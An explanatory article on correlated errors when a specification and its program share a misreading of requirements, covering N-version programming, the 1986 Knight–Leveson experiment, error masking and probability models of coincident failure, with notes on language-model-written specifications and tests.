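# Correlated errors when specifications and code share one misunderstanding of requirements

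## How a specification checks a program, and what it cannot catch

Software verification means checking a program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. If both rest on the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted, they match, so the check passes and the user gets the wrong software. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors because a mistake in one text makes the same mistake in the other more likely. Researchers studied them from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly in programs that separate people had written from one document. Interest in the subject has returned because a single language model, an AI system that generates text and code, now often writes the specification, the program and the tests.

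### From a request to a program

A requirement is what the user wants the software to do. Users usually state it in ordinary language and leave things out. For example, a shop owner might ask for a till that will "give a discount to customers over 65", meaning that someone aged exactly 65 pays full price. A reader could easily take the same words to mean "65 or over". Nothing in the sentence rules that out, so only the owner can say which meaning is right.

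Programmers often get requests that can be read in more than one way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep a single 2 and another would drop both. A human developer can ask which is meant, but a language model tends to pick one reading and write the code. In an experiment reported in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote Python functions with ChatGPT-4o from loosely worded tasks. Participants who first had to write down constraints, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and forbidden behaviour produced code with 47.2% fewer failures on hidden tests than participants who just prompted the model. A lighter template cut failures by only 8.7%. The researchers based the hidden tests partly on their own idea of plausible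 rules for each task, so some of the failures were arguably wrong guesses about what the researchers had in mind, but anyone who programs from another person's description has to make such guesses.

A specification replaces the sentence with something exact enough to check a program against, and a formal specification is one that a machine can check. For the till, the specification might be that the discount applies exactly when the customer's age is greater than 65. Programmers often write specifications as contracts, which pair a condition on the inputs (the precondition) with a condition on the result (the postcondition). The program is the set of instructions that the till runs, and in an example this small it looks almost the same as the specification. The difference is clearer in a larger example such as sorting, where the specification describes what a sorted list is and the program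 is a series of comparisons and swaps.

Suppose the programmer types "greater than or equal to" where "greater than" belongs. That is a fault, a mistake in the program text. A failure is a wrong result on a particular input, and this fault causes failures at only one age.

### What a test or a proof establishes

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. The oracle is whatever decides the correct result: a specification, a trusted reference program, or a person who works it out by hand. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues drew on a collection of 694 publications about where oracles come from. They define, for theoretical purposes, a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. When neither a specification nor a reference program can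 decide the correct result, a person has to.

Tests cover finitely many inputs. If the shop's tests use ages 30 and 70, the faulty till passes them all. A proof covers every possible input, and a verifier, the software that checks whether such a proof holds, would reject the faulty till because its result at 65 contradicts the specification. Lahiri also describes an approach between the two, in which the program checks each result against the specification as it runs. That would catch the fault when the first 65-year-old comes in.

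A proof is much stronger than a test, but it establishes only that the code meets the specification. As Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *claimcheck*, a verifier works from the specification and the code, never from the natural-language requirement. It therefore cannot establish whether the specification meets the requirement. According to Lahiri, the only oracle for a specification is the user.

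Amster and colleagues work with 182 small examples in Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts and a verifier. In every example, the contract does not match the requirement, but the program passes verification. The benchmark that supplied the examples included only ones that pass, so the figure does not measure how common such cases are. The examples do show how little the verifier's approval depends on the requirement. In 60 of them, the benchmark's makers had changed the contract and the program together, so that both were wrong but consistent with each other.

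### Five outcomes of one check

If one person writes a specification for the till, another writes the program, and a verifier compares the two for every age, there are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Specification | Program gives the discount when | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Discount exactly when age is over 65 | age is over 65 | Passes, rightly |
| Only the program wrong | Discount exactly when age is over 65 | age is 65 or over | Fails at 65 |
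| Both wrong in the same way | Discount exactly when age is 65 or over | age is 65 or over | Passes, wrongly |
| Both wrong in different ways | Discount exactly when age is 65 or over | age is over 56 | Fails from 57 to 64 |
| Weak specification | Everyone over 65 gets the discount | age is 65 or over | Passes, wrongly |

Verification is meant to catch a wrong program when the specification is right. A right program with a wrong specification fails the same check at the same stage, so the failure alone does not show which one to change, and somebody has to ask the owner of the requirements.

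When the specification and the code both contain "65 or over", the check finds no mismatch, and the shop gives 65-year-olds a discount that the owner never offered. More checking against the specification will not help, because a tester who works from it will also expect a discount at 65.

Different mistakes in a specification and its program are less dangerous than a shared one, because a check can reveal that the two disagree. Suppose the writer of a till's specification misreads the owner's wish as "65 or over", and the programmer swaps the digits and types 56. The check fails at 57, and someone investigates. But an engineer who treats the specification as the authority will change the program to "65 or over", and the till will then pass its check with the owner's wish still misread. To find ambiguities in a specification, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving the text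 to two engineers or two language models and looking for differences in their programs' visible behaviour.

The weak specification is a different problem, because nobody has misread anything. It correctly states that everyone over 65 gets the discount, but its author left out that nobody else does. The programmer also understood the owner, but made a typing error. The program still passes the check, as would a till that gave the discount to everybody. In the standard example, given by Amster and colleagues, a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

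Experts miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to repeat. Reviewers had labelled it strong, but an empty result satisfies it because it doesn't require the common items to appear. An automated check found the gap. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications and programs in the proof language Lean, most of the mistakes in the specifications that Anthropic's model Claude had written were also missing constraints. Claude itself classified the mistakes, so the proportions warrant some caution.

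Test suites can be weak in the same way. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals and derive tests from the same manuals. The agents' version of make, the tool that assembles large programs from many source files, passed every agent-written test but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps only when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and repairs took about another week. In less, a program for viewing files, eleven command-line options had no effect, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests had checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

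*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a correct program should pass when checked against a faithful specification, and an incorrect one should fail. If an incorrect program passes, something is wrong with the specification. But people run these checks when they do not know whether the program is correct, so they cannot tell from a pass whether the program is correct or the specification is wrong.

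### Shared misreading and copied error

Two histories can lead to a specification and a program that both give the discount at 65.

In a shared misreading, the specification writer and the programmer each read the owner's sentence and take it to mean "65 or over", even if neither has seen the other's work. In a copied error, only one person interprets the sentence. For example, the programmer gets it wrong, and a tester who is short of time opens the code, finds that the discount starts at 65, and writes a test that expects this. The tester might have understood the owner's sentence correctly if they had worked from it alone. Someone who writes a specification by describing an existing program can copy its errors in the same way.

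A specification can copy mistakes from the program or from its tests. Wang and colleagues warn that a specification inferred only from a faulty program will encode the faulty behaviour, and they call such specifications "misled". *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system for finding programming tasks whose tests do not match their descriptions. The system withholds the tests from the model that writes the specification, because a mistake in the tests would otherwise pass into the specification that is supposed to expose it.

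Keeping the specification writer and the programmer from seeing each other's work is a good defence against copying, but it does nothing against a shared misreading, since both still start from the same requirement. Clearer wording of the requirement, a question to its owner, or a writer who is likely to understand it differently can help with that. Copying and shared misreading can't be told apart from the finished texts, only by knowing what each writer saw before writing. This also affects research. Wang and colleagues sort specifications by how they behave on test cases, which cannot distinguish a model that copied a fault from one that misread the requirement just as the programmer had.

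Both routes are short when one model writes everything. An AI coding agent, a language model that can edit and run code, takes instructions in ordinary language and can draft a specification in minutes before implementing it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and found that agents drafted most of the specifications and also wrote most of the tests that checked the code. Most of the practitioners who used such tools without having built one read the specifications only in part, or left the review to other agents. (Many of these documents are plain prose, and so closer to a tidied requirement than to something a machine could check.)

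### N-version programming as the nearest evidence

Engineers relied on separate authors long before this. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions on the same inputs and takes the majority output, so two correct versions outvote one faulty one. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two systems that used only a pair of programs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the two outputs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if they differed. Expense limited the method's use, because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Cheap model-written programs have now revived interest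 in it, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Advocates also expected N-version programming to make testing easier, because testers could accept any output on which two versions agreed instead of working out the correct output themselves. People make nearly the same inference when a program agrees with its specification, so the N-version experiments are the closest experimental evidence on the question. The reliability of this inference depends on how often versions fail together. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) distinguishes the modest assumption that teams working apart will tend to make different mistakes from the much stronger assumption that their failures are statistically independent. Statistical independence means that one version's failure on an input does not change the chance that another version fails on it. Keeping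 teams apart does not guarantee this. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still make mistakes in the same difficult places, such as boundary conditions (for example, the step from 65 to 66). Their 1986 experiment found far more coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, than independence would predict.

Versions of a program do the same job in the same sort of notation, so they can share any mistake that a program can contain. A specification differs from a program in form and purpose. A specification of sorting has no loop, so it cannot share a loop that stops one item too early. For slips of that sort, a specification ought to be a better check than a second program, and the N-version results may be too pessimistic. But a specification and a program can still share a misreading of the requirements, because misreadings happen before anyone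 chooses a notation. "65 or over" can be written as easily in a contract as in code. Knight and Leveson similarly complain that in an earlier experiment with specifications in three different languages, one person had written all three, so their independence was "syntactic only".

Bishop contrasts software versions with the protections of a nuclear plant, where a concrete containment, shutdown rods and boronated water work in quite different ways. A specification and a program are less alike than two software versions but more alike than those protections. They are different kinds of thing, but both come from one request, and often from one author. The N-version teams worked separately by design, so their results are evidence about the misreadings and slips that separate people share. The results don't measure copied errors, which can arise only when one author sees the other's text.

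## The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986

By the early 1980s several research groups had run N-version experiments, and some had found common faults, meaning the same or an equivalent mistake in more than one version. None had set out to measure whether versions fail independently. In two of the experiments the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not detect a mistake that both versions shared. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test independence, with many more versions and a reference program to decide which outputs were right.

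### The task and the programs

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all in graduate or final-year classes, each wrote a Pascal procedure for an imaginary anti-missile system. The task came from an aerospace company. The procedure receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks fifteen conditions, such as whether any two consecutive points are more than a certain distance apart or any three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a certain area. Other inputs set these distances and areas, select which conditions matter and specify how to combine them. The procedure may launch an interceptor only if all the required combinations are true.

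All 27 worked from the same specification, written in English with some mathematics. The Research Triangle Institute had run into ambiguities in an earlier text during a three-version experiment, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it with those in mind. The new text settles many boundary cases of the kind that caused trouble for the shop's till. For instance, one condition depends on which quadrant of the plane a point falls in, and the specification assigns points on the axes to particular quadrants, such as (0,0) to the first and (−1,0) to the second. Students emailed questions about the specification's meaning, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. These steps removed many opportunities for misreading.

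Students could choose their own methods. They could consult textbooks and mathematicians but not each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The researchers generated a different set for every program, because a single set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

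Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs. At one unusual radar event every ten minutes, a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million. For each input a program produces 241 true-or-false results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of fifteen and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 differed from the result of a reference program, which they called the gold program, or if the program being tested stopped with an error. The gold program had already run on several million test cases in the earlier experiment. As with any program used as an oracle, a mistake common to it and all 27 versions would have counted as correct behaviour. Knight and Leveson considered that very unlikely, and pointed out that undetected common faults would only strengthen their conclusion.

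### How often the programs failed together

Individually, the programs were very good. Six of them never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the million inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656. The students' estimates of their own programs' reliability ranged from 75% to 100%, and most of the programs did better than estimated.

But two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs. The table compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the versions had failed independently, each at its own failure rate.

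| Versions that failed on an input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | about 981,165 |
| One | 15,206 | about 18,708 |
| Two | 551 | about 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |

Failures clustered on the same inputs, which also left slightly more inputs than expected on which every version was right.

In some pairs, one version failed on every input where the other did. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Comparing the two versions would have revealed none of version 8's failures, unless the two were wrong about different results among the 241. Version 8 would have looked faultless, since only version 20 was wrong on the other 613 inputs. Every common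 fault in the researchers' first analysis involved programs from both universities, so conversations between classmates cannot explain these faults.

### The test of independence

The statistical test uses the hypothesis that the versions fail independently to calculate how many inputs should make two or more of them fail. Let p₁ be the probability that version 1 fails on a random input, p₂ the same for version 2, and so on. Each probability is estimated by dividing that version's number of failures by one million. Version 3, for example, failed 2,297 times, so the estimate of p₃ is 0.002297.

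If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their 27 probabilities of success:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) ≈ 0.981165

To get the probability that exactly one fails, take each version in turn, replace its probability of success in that product with its probability of failure, and add up the 27 results:

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇) ≈ 0.018708

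Whatever is left is the probability that two or more fail:

1 − P₀ − P₁ ≈ 0.000127

Over a million inputs, that comes to about 127. Pairs that include one bad program, version 22, contribute about 90 of the 127.

Even under independence, the count would vary by chance. It would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.000127 × 0.999873), or about 11.3. The observed 1,255 is 1,128 more than expected, or about 100 standard deviations. Knight and Leveson give this ratio, the statistic z, as 100.51. (Their figure corresponds to an expected count of about 126. The failure counts they printed give 127, as Shape of Code also calculated, and a z of 100.2.) A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly for very rare events, but Shape of Code notes that this makes no difference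 with a gap this large.

Although the versions did not fail independently, the published counts allow an estimate of how useful it would be to compare two of them. Two versions chosen at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, where independence would predict 0.4. When one version failed, a second version chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time. Comparing the two would therefore have exposed about 98% of a version's failures on average, provided that somebody could then work out which program was right. That is a useful check, but independence would predict more than 99.9%. The average also hides pairs like versions 8 and 20, where comparison would have exposed virtually none of one version's failures.

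### Slips and misconceptions

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the others were simple coding mistakes. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path, so the function returned whatever was in memory, causing 607 failures. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures.

The two common faults they describe in detail have more to do with understanding. Several conditions require the program to compare angles, and four of the 27 programmers compared the angles' cosines instead. With unlimited precision this would be correct, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the specification required all comparisons to use six significant digits, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. For example, angles of 179.95 and 180 degrees are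 3.14072 and 3.14159 in radians. Their cosines are −0.9999996 and −1, which are the same when rounded to six digits, so a program that compares cosines treats the angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, all in borderline cases, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

The other common fault concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect them by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at one end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. The programmers had made the same mistake, but it caused more failures in one program because the algorithms around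 it differed.

Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault on a poor understanding of geometry. They thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity, inconsistency or omission in the specification. The two faults support this judgement. The specification asks for angles to be compared to six digits, and no reading of that allows comparing cosines instead.

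The experiment is therefore evidence that people share misconceptions about a problem even when they have understood the requirements. The researchers had taken care to leave few ambiguous sentences in the specification, so the experiment does not measure how often people misread such sentences in the same way.

A specification would help with some of these misconceptions more than others. Someone writing a formal specification of the launch conditions would have no reason to mention cosines, so checking a program against it should expose the cosine fault. But the same person might well define three points as lying on a line when the angle between them is zero, and a program with the straight-line fault would then satisfy the specification.

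So many of the surviving faults may have been shared because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, as Knight and Leveson suspected. The students' questionnaire answers fit this explanation, since they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most troublesome. Another possible reason is that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than misconceptions. If so, more testing could reduce the number of faults while increasing the proportion that several programs share.

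### Different mistakes that fail on the same inputs

Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced each version's failures to the underlying faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but programs with apparently different errors also failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. They concluded that certain special cases in the input cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

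Different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. If the radar reported three points on a line, one program might mishandle them when measuring an angle, and another when finding the smallest circle that contains them. Comparing the two faulty passages would not reveal a common mistake.

Paul Ammann and Knight had already mapped the inputs on which some of these programs fail, in work that Knight (1987) reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. They varied two of an input's many coordinates, held the rest fixed, and plotted where the program gave a wrong result. At the resolution they used, the typical failure region had no correct results inside its boundary. The regions varied so much in size that they spaced their trial points 0.2 units apart to map one and a millionth of a unit apart to map another. If the failure regions of two programs overlap,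 both programs fail throughout the overlap, whatever mistakes produced the regions.

A reviewer who finds no shared mistake when reading two programs, or a specification and a program, therefore cannot conclude that the two will be wrong on different inputs. Brilliant and colleagues also doubted that small changes in how people develop software would greatly reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

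### The critics and the reply

Advocates of N-version programming disputed both the methods and the result. Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, the technique's co-inventor, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in their 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that the programmers were students doing coursework. Knight and Leveson replied that every university experiment had used students, including those at UCLA, which differed mainly in paying the students a salary and having them work in pairs over a summer. Experience did not seem to prevent correlated faults in their own experiment. A participant at Irvine with more than ten years of professional scientific programming had faults that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no professional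 experience. Shape of Code suggests that the use of students probably explains the high failure rate, since later studies with human programmers found lower rates. But programs that fail less often can still fail together, as they did when researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in 2026.

Another complaint was that 200 acceptance tests are far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the acceptance test only made sure the programs were fit for the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own work. The students' versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA researchers may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

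More testing might not have removed the common faults. In a study of eight other programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults responsible for correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because people who construct test data are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers are likely to make. People who write specifications may make them too.

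Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu also argued that their own experiment contradicted the result. Teams at UCLA had written six versions of a flight-control program in six languages, and found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that the experiment had not tested whether the versions failed independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can also cause coincident failures. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers little room to differ. The UCLA researchers had looked for faults partly by comparing the versions with each other, and programs with nearly the same design are likely to agree even when they are wrong.

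Mark Joseph, another former student of Avizienis, objected to the way Knight and Leveson counted failures. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of the versions make the same error, but they had counted any input on which a majority failed. The distinction hardly matters for this task because a true-or-false result has only one wrong value, so two versions that are wrong about the same result must agree. When the researchers repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome did not change.

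The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs, which teams had written under rules close to UCLA's, and also found that the versions did not fail independently.

### Error masking

Bishop describes a source of coincident failures that has nothing to do with shared mistakes. He and his colleagues discovered it in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which they could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults they calculated a dependency factor,

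D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

where A and B are versions with one fault each. Independent failures give a D of 1. A higher value means that the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, and a lower value means less often. Many high values came from faults that the team already knew to be common. But in some groups of fault pairs D was high and almost constant, even though the faults had little or nothing in common.

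The cause was the way the programs combined their intermediate results. Suppose an alarm sounds if any one of several conditions is true (a logical OR). If a program wrongly calculates one condition as false while another is true, the alarm still sounds and nobody notices the error. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false. That depends on the inputs rather than the faults, so it happens on the same inputs in every version.

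A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let version A make an internal error with probability a and version B with probability b, independently of each other, and let q be the probability that the other conditions are all false. Version A then fails visibly with probability aq and version B with probability bq. Both fail visibly with probability abq, because the error in each shows at the same moments. Therefore

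D = abq / (aq × bq) = 1/q

If the other conditions are all false one time in ten, the versions will fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, however rare the internal errors are.

The launch interceptor task contains many such combinations. Most of its conditions are met if at least one set of points has some property, so a program can misjudge one triangle and still give the right result because another triangle is large enough. Bishop estimates that masking could produce dependency factors of one or two orders of magnitude in this task, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case.

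Masking seriously qualifies the overall result, since shared failures over all pairs of versions were about 36 times as common as independence predicts, which is within the range that masking could produce. But on Bishop's estimate, masking cannot explain the dependency factor for versions 8 and 20, which is above 1,000. It also cannot explain the equivalent mistakes that the researchers found by reading the programs. Bishop reports that the NASA programs, which gave errors little chance to mask each other, failed together too, largely because of nearly identical faults. Knight and Leveson's choice of task may therefore have greatly increased the dependence they measured, but it does not explain why there was any.

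### Whether voting still pays

Knight and Leveson said that an N-version system's reliability could be lower than a calculation based on independence would suggest, but they did not say that N-version programming was useless. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) compared spending money on several ordinary versions with a vote against spending it on one version of the highest achievable quality. Hatton concluded that several versions with a vote were significantly more reliable than even state-of-the-art single programs, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

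The 1986 data give this argument some support. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from them that an average version fails on about 0.07% of inputs, while an average group of three with majority voting fails on about 0.0037%, or about 19 times less often. If failures were independent, the rates in the original paper imply that voting would make them about 640 times rarer. Coincident failures therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining benefit was still large. Given that six of the 27 versions never failed, Bishop puts the chance that a majority of three versions are fault-free at 12.6%, so most of the benefit must have come from faulty programs that failed on different inputs.

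Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from 19 times to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen, which broadly agrees with Hatton. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting made failures only two to five times rarer in the four test conditions where single versions were most reliable, but 64 and 12 times rarer in the two where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was meant to answer this question, but the conflict was enough for them to reject the idea that several versions are always the better investment.

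Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Boeing decided this because separate teams would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers, and this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Isolation can thus keep a team from finding out that it has misunderstood what the system is for.

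## Probability models of why separate authors fail together

The programmers in the 1986 experiment worked separately, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown why this could be expected in general. If some inputs are harder to handle than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never communicate. The argument does not depend on the kind of text being written, so it also applies to a specification and a program. Later researchers used related mathematics to ask how much a proof and a set of tests can add to each other when both may start from the same wrong specification.

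### Difficulty varies from input to input

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program from the same specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. Later papers call θ the difficulty function. A program written by a randomly chosen member of this population fails on x with probability θ(x).

In this model, developing two versions separately means picking two programmers at random, with neither choice affecting the other. On any one input their failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all inputs, and weighting each by how often it occurs, gives

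P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how widely θ varies around its average. If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]². The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. So in any realistic task, two versions should on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

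Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under changing conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the tosses were independent, both coins would land tails 25% of the time, but they actually do so (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26%, of the time. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes a tail on the other more likely too.

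A failure is a clue of the same kind, because it suggests that the input is a hard one. The probability that a second version fails when the first has failed is

E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

Littlewood and colleagues work through a toy problem with five possible inputs and four possible programs. The most common input, which occurs 99% of the time, never causes a failure. The other four have difficulties between 10% and 70%. On average, a program fails 0.58% of the time, but two programs picked at random both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

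Eckhardt and Lee therefore warn that programs with low failure rates can still be strongly dependent, because dependence comes from how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. They had no data on real difficulty functions, so they made one up. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each remaining input causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. If such programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With this difficulty function, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to reach that failure rate.

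Voting can make failure more likely on an input that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of them fail on it, a vote among three versions fails about 65% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot make the average system worse if no input has a difficulty above one half. A requirement that most readers misunderstand violates that condition, and adding more readers would make the misunderstanding look better supported.

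The word "difficulty" is slightly misleading, because θ can vary for reasons unrelated to what programmers find hard. Bishop found one such reason, error masking, in the reactor programs. Wherever masking hides the error, θ is zero, and this variation alone produces the dependence that Bishop measured. An ambiguous sentence in the specification also raises θ on the inputs it concerns. The formula gives the same result whatever the cause, so nobody can use it to decide whether to rewrite the sentence or train the programmers.

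The model also cannot predict how a particular pair will behave, because its results are averages over all the pairs a project might have produced. One pair may never fail together while another always does. Estimating θ(x) for a new task would take many separately written programs, which, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a real project never has.

### Authors who find different things hard

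In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population of programmers using the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the methods to differ. If method A has the difficulty function θA and method B has θB, then

P(both versions fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When the two methods are identical, it equals the variance in the earlier formula.

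With a negative covariance, two versions would fail together less often than independence predicts. In the extreme case, where every input is completely safe under at least one of the methods, they would never fail together, however faulty each was. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case.

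Bishop describes a less artificial example, in which negative correlation arose without anyone planning it. Two of the reactor programs had faults in similar functions that returned a single true-or-false value. One fault could only turn a 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so whenever one function was wrong the other was right. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project before the versions exist.

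### A specification and a program as two readings

Neither pair of researchers applied their model to a specification and a program, but the same arithmetic works if clauses of the requirement replace inputs. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it.

Suppose a requirement has 100 clauses. Ninety are plain, and a reader has a 1% chance of misreading each one. The other ten are ambiguous, like the shop owner's "over 65", and a reader has a 50% chance of misreading each one. One person writes the specification and another writes the code. For now, assume that each clause has only one wrong reading, so two people who misread it always agree.

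The average chance of misreading a clause is

E[θ] = (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.059

so the code misreads 5.9 clauses on average. If misreadings were independent, the specification would contain the same mistake for 5.9% of those. But the chance that both authors misread a clause is the average of θ²:

E[θ²] = (90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.02509

Dividing 0.02509 by 0.059 gives 0.425, so about 43% of the code's misreadings also appear in the specification. The variance is 0.02509 − 0.059², or 0.0216, and the formula with the variance gives the same result, 0.059 + 0.0216/0.059 = 0.425.

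If one person writes both the specification and the code from the same reading of the requirement, every misreading in the code also appears in the specification. The table compares the three cases and also gives the chance that a clause is misread even though the specification and the code agree on it.

| How the two texts arise | Code misreadings repeated in the specification | Misread clauses in the code that the check exposes | Chance that an agreed clause is misread |
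|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misreadings | 5.9% | 5.6 of 5.9 | 0.4% |
| Two separate authors | about 43% | 3.4 of 5.9 | 2.7% |
| One reading in both texts | 100% | none | 5.9% |

A check between separate authors is thus worth having. It finds more than half of the misreadings, and a clause that passes is less than half as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. About 2.5 of the 3.4 misreadings it finds are in the hard clauses, where the two authors often disagree. But their agreement is reassuring only on the plain clauses. When both authors agree on a plain clause, the chance that it is misread drops from 1% to about 0.01%. When they agree on a hard clause, the chance stays at 50%, because both authors are right a quarter of the time and both are wrong a quarter of the time. If 60% of readers misread a clause, agreement raises the chance that the code is wrong from 60% to 69%.

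These figures assume that two people who misread the same clause misread it in the same way. Suppose instead that they choose the same wrong reading with probability a. The share of the code's misreadings that the specification repeats is then 0.425 × a, and the check exposes the rest as mismatches. With two equally popular wrong readings, a is one half and the share falls to 21%. With three, it falls to 14%. If 90% of those who misread the clause choose one wrong reading and 10% choose another, a is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and the share is still 35%. "Over 65" has one obvious wrong reading, so a is close to 1. A long rule about how several discounts combine could be misread in many ways, so two people would be less likely to choose the same one. Agreement is then some evidence of a correct reading, even on the hard clauses. With two equally popular wrong readings, the chance that both people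 have misread a hard clause they agree on falls from a half to a third. If the specification and the code both come from a single reading, the share stays at 100% however many wrong readings there are.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula counts two versions as failing together even if they give different wrong answers, which comparing their outputs would detect.

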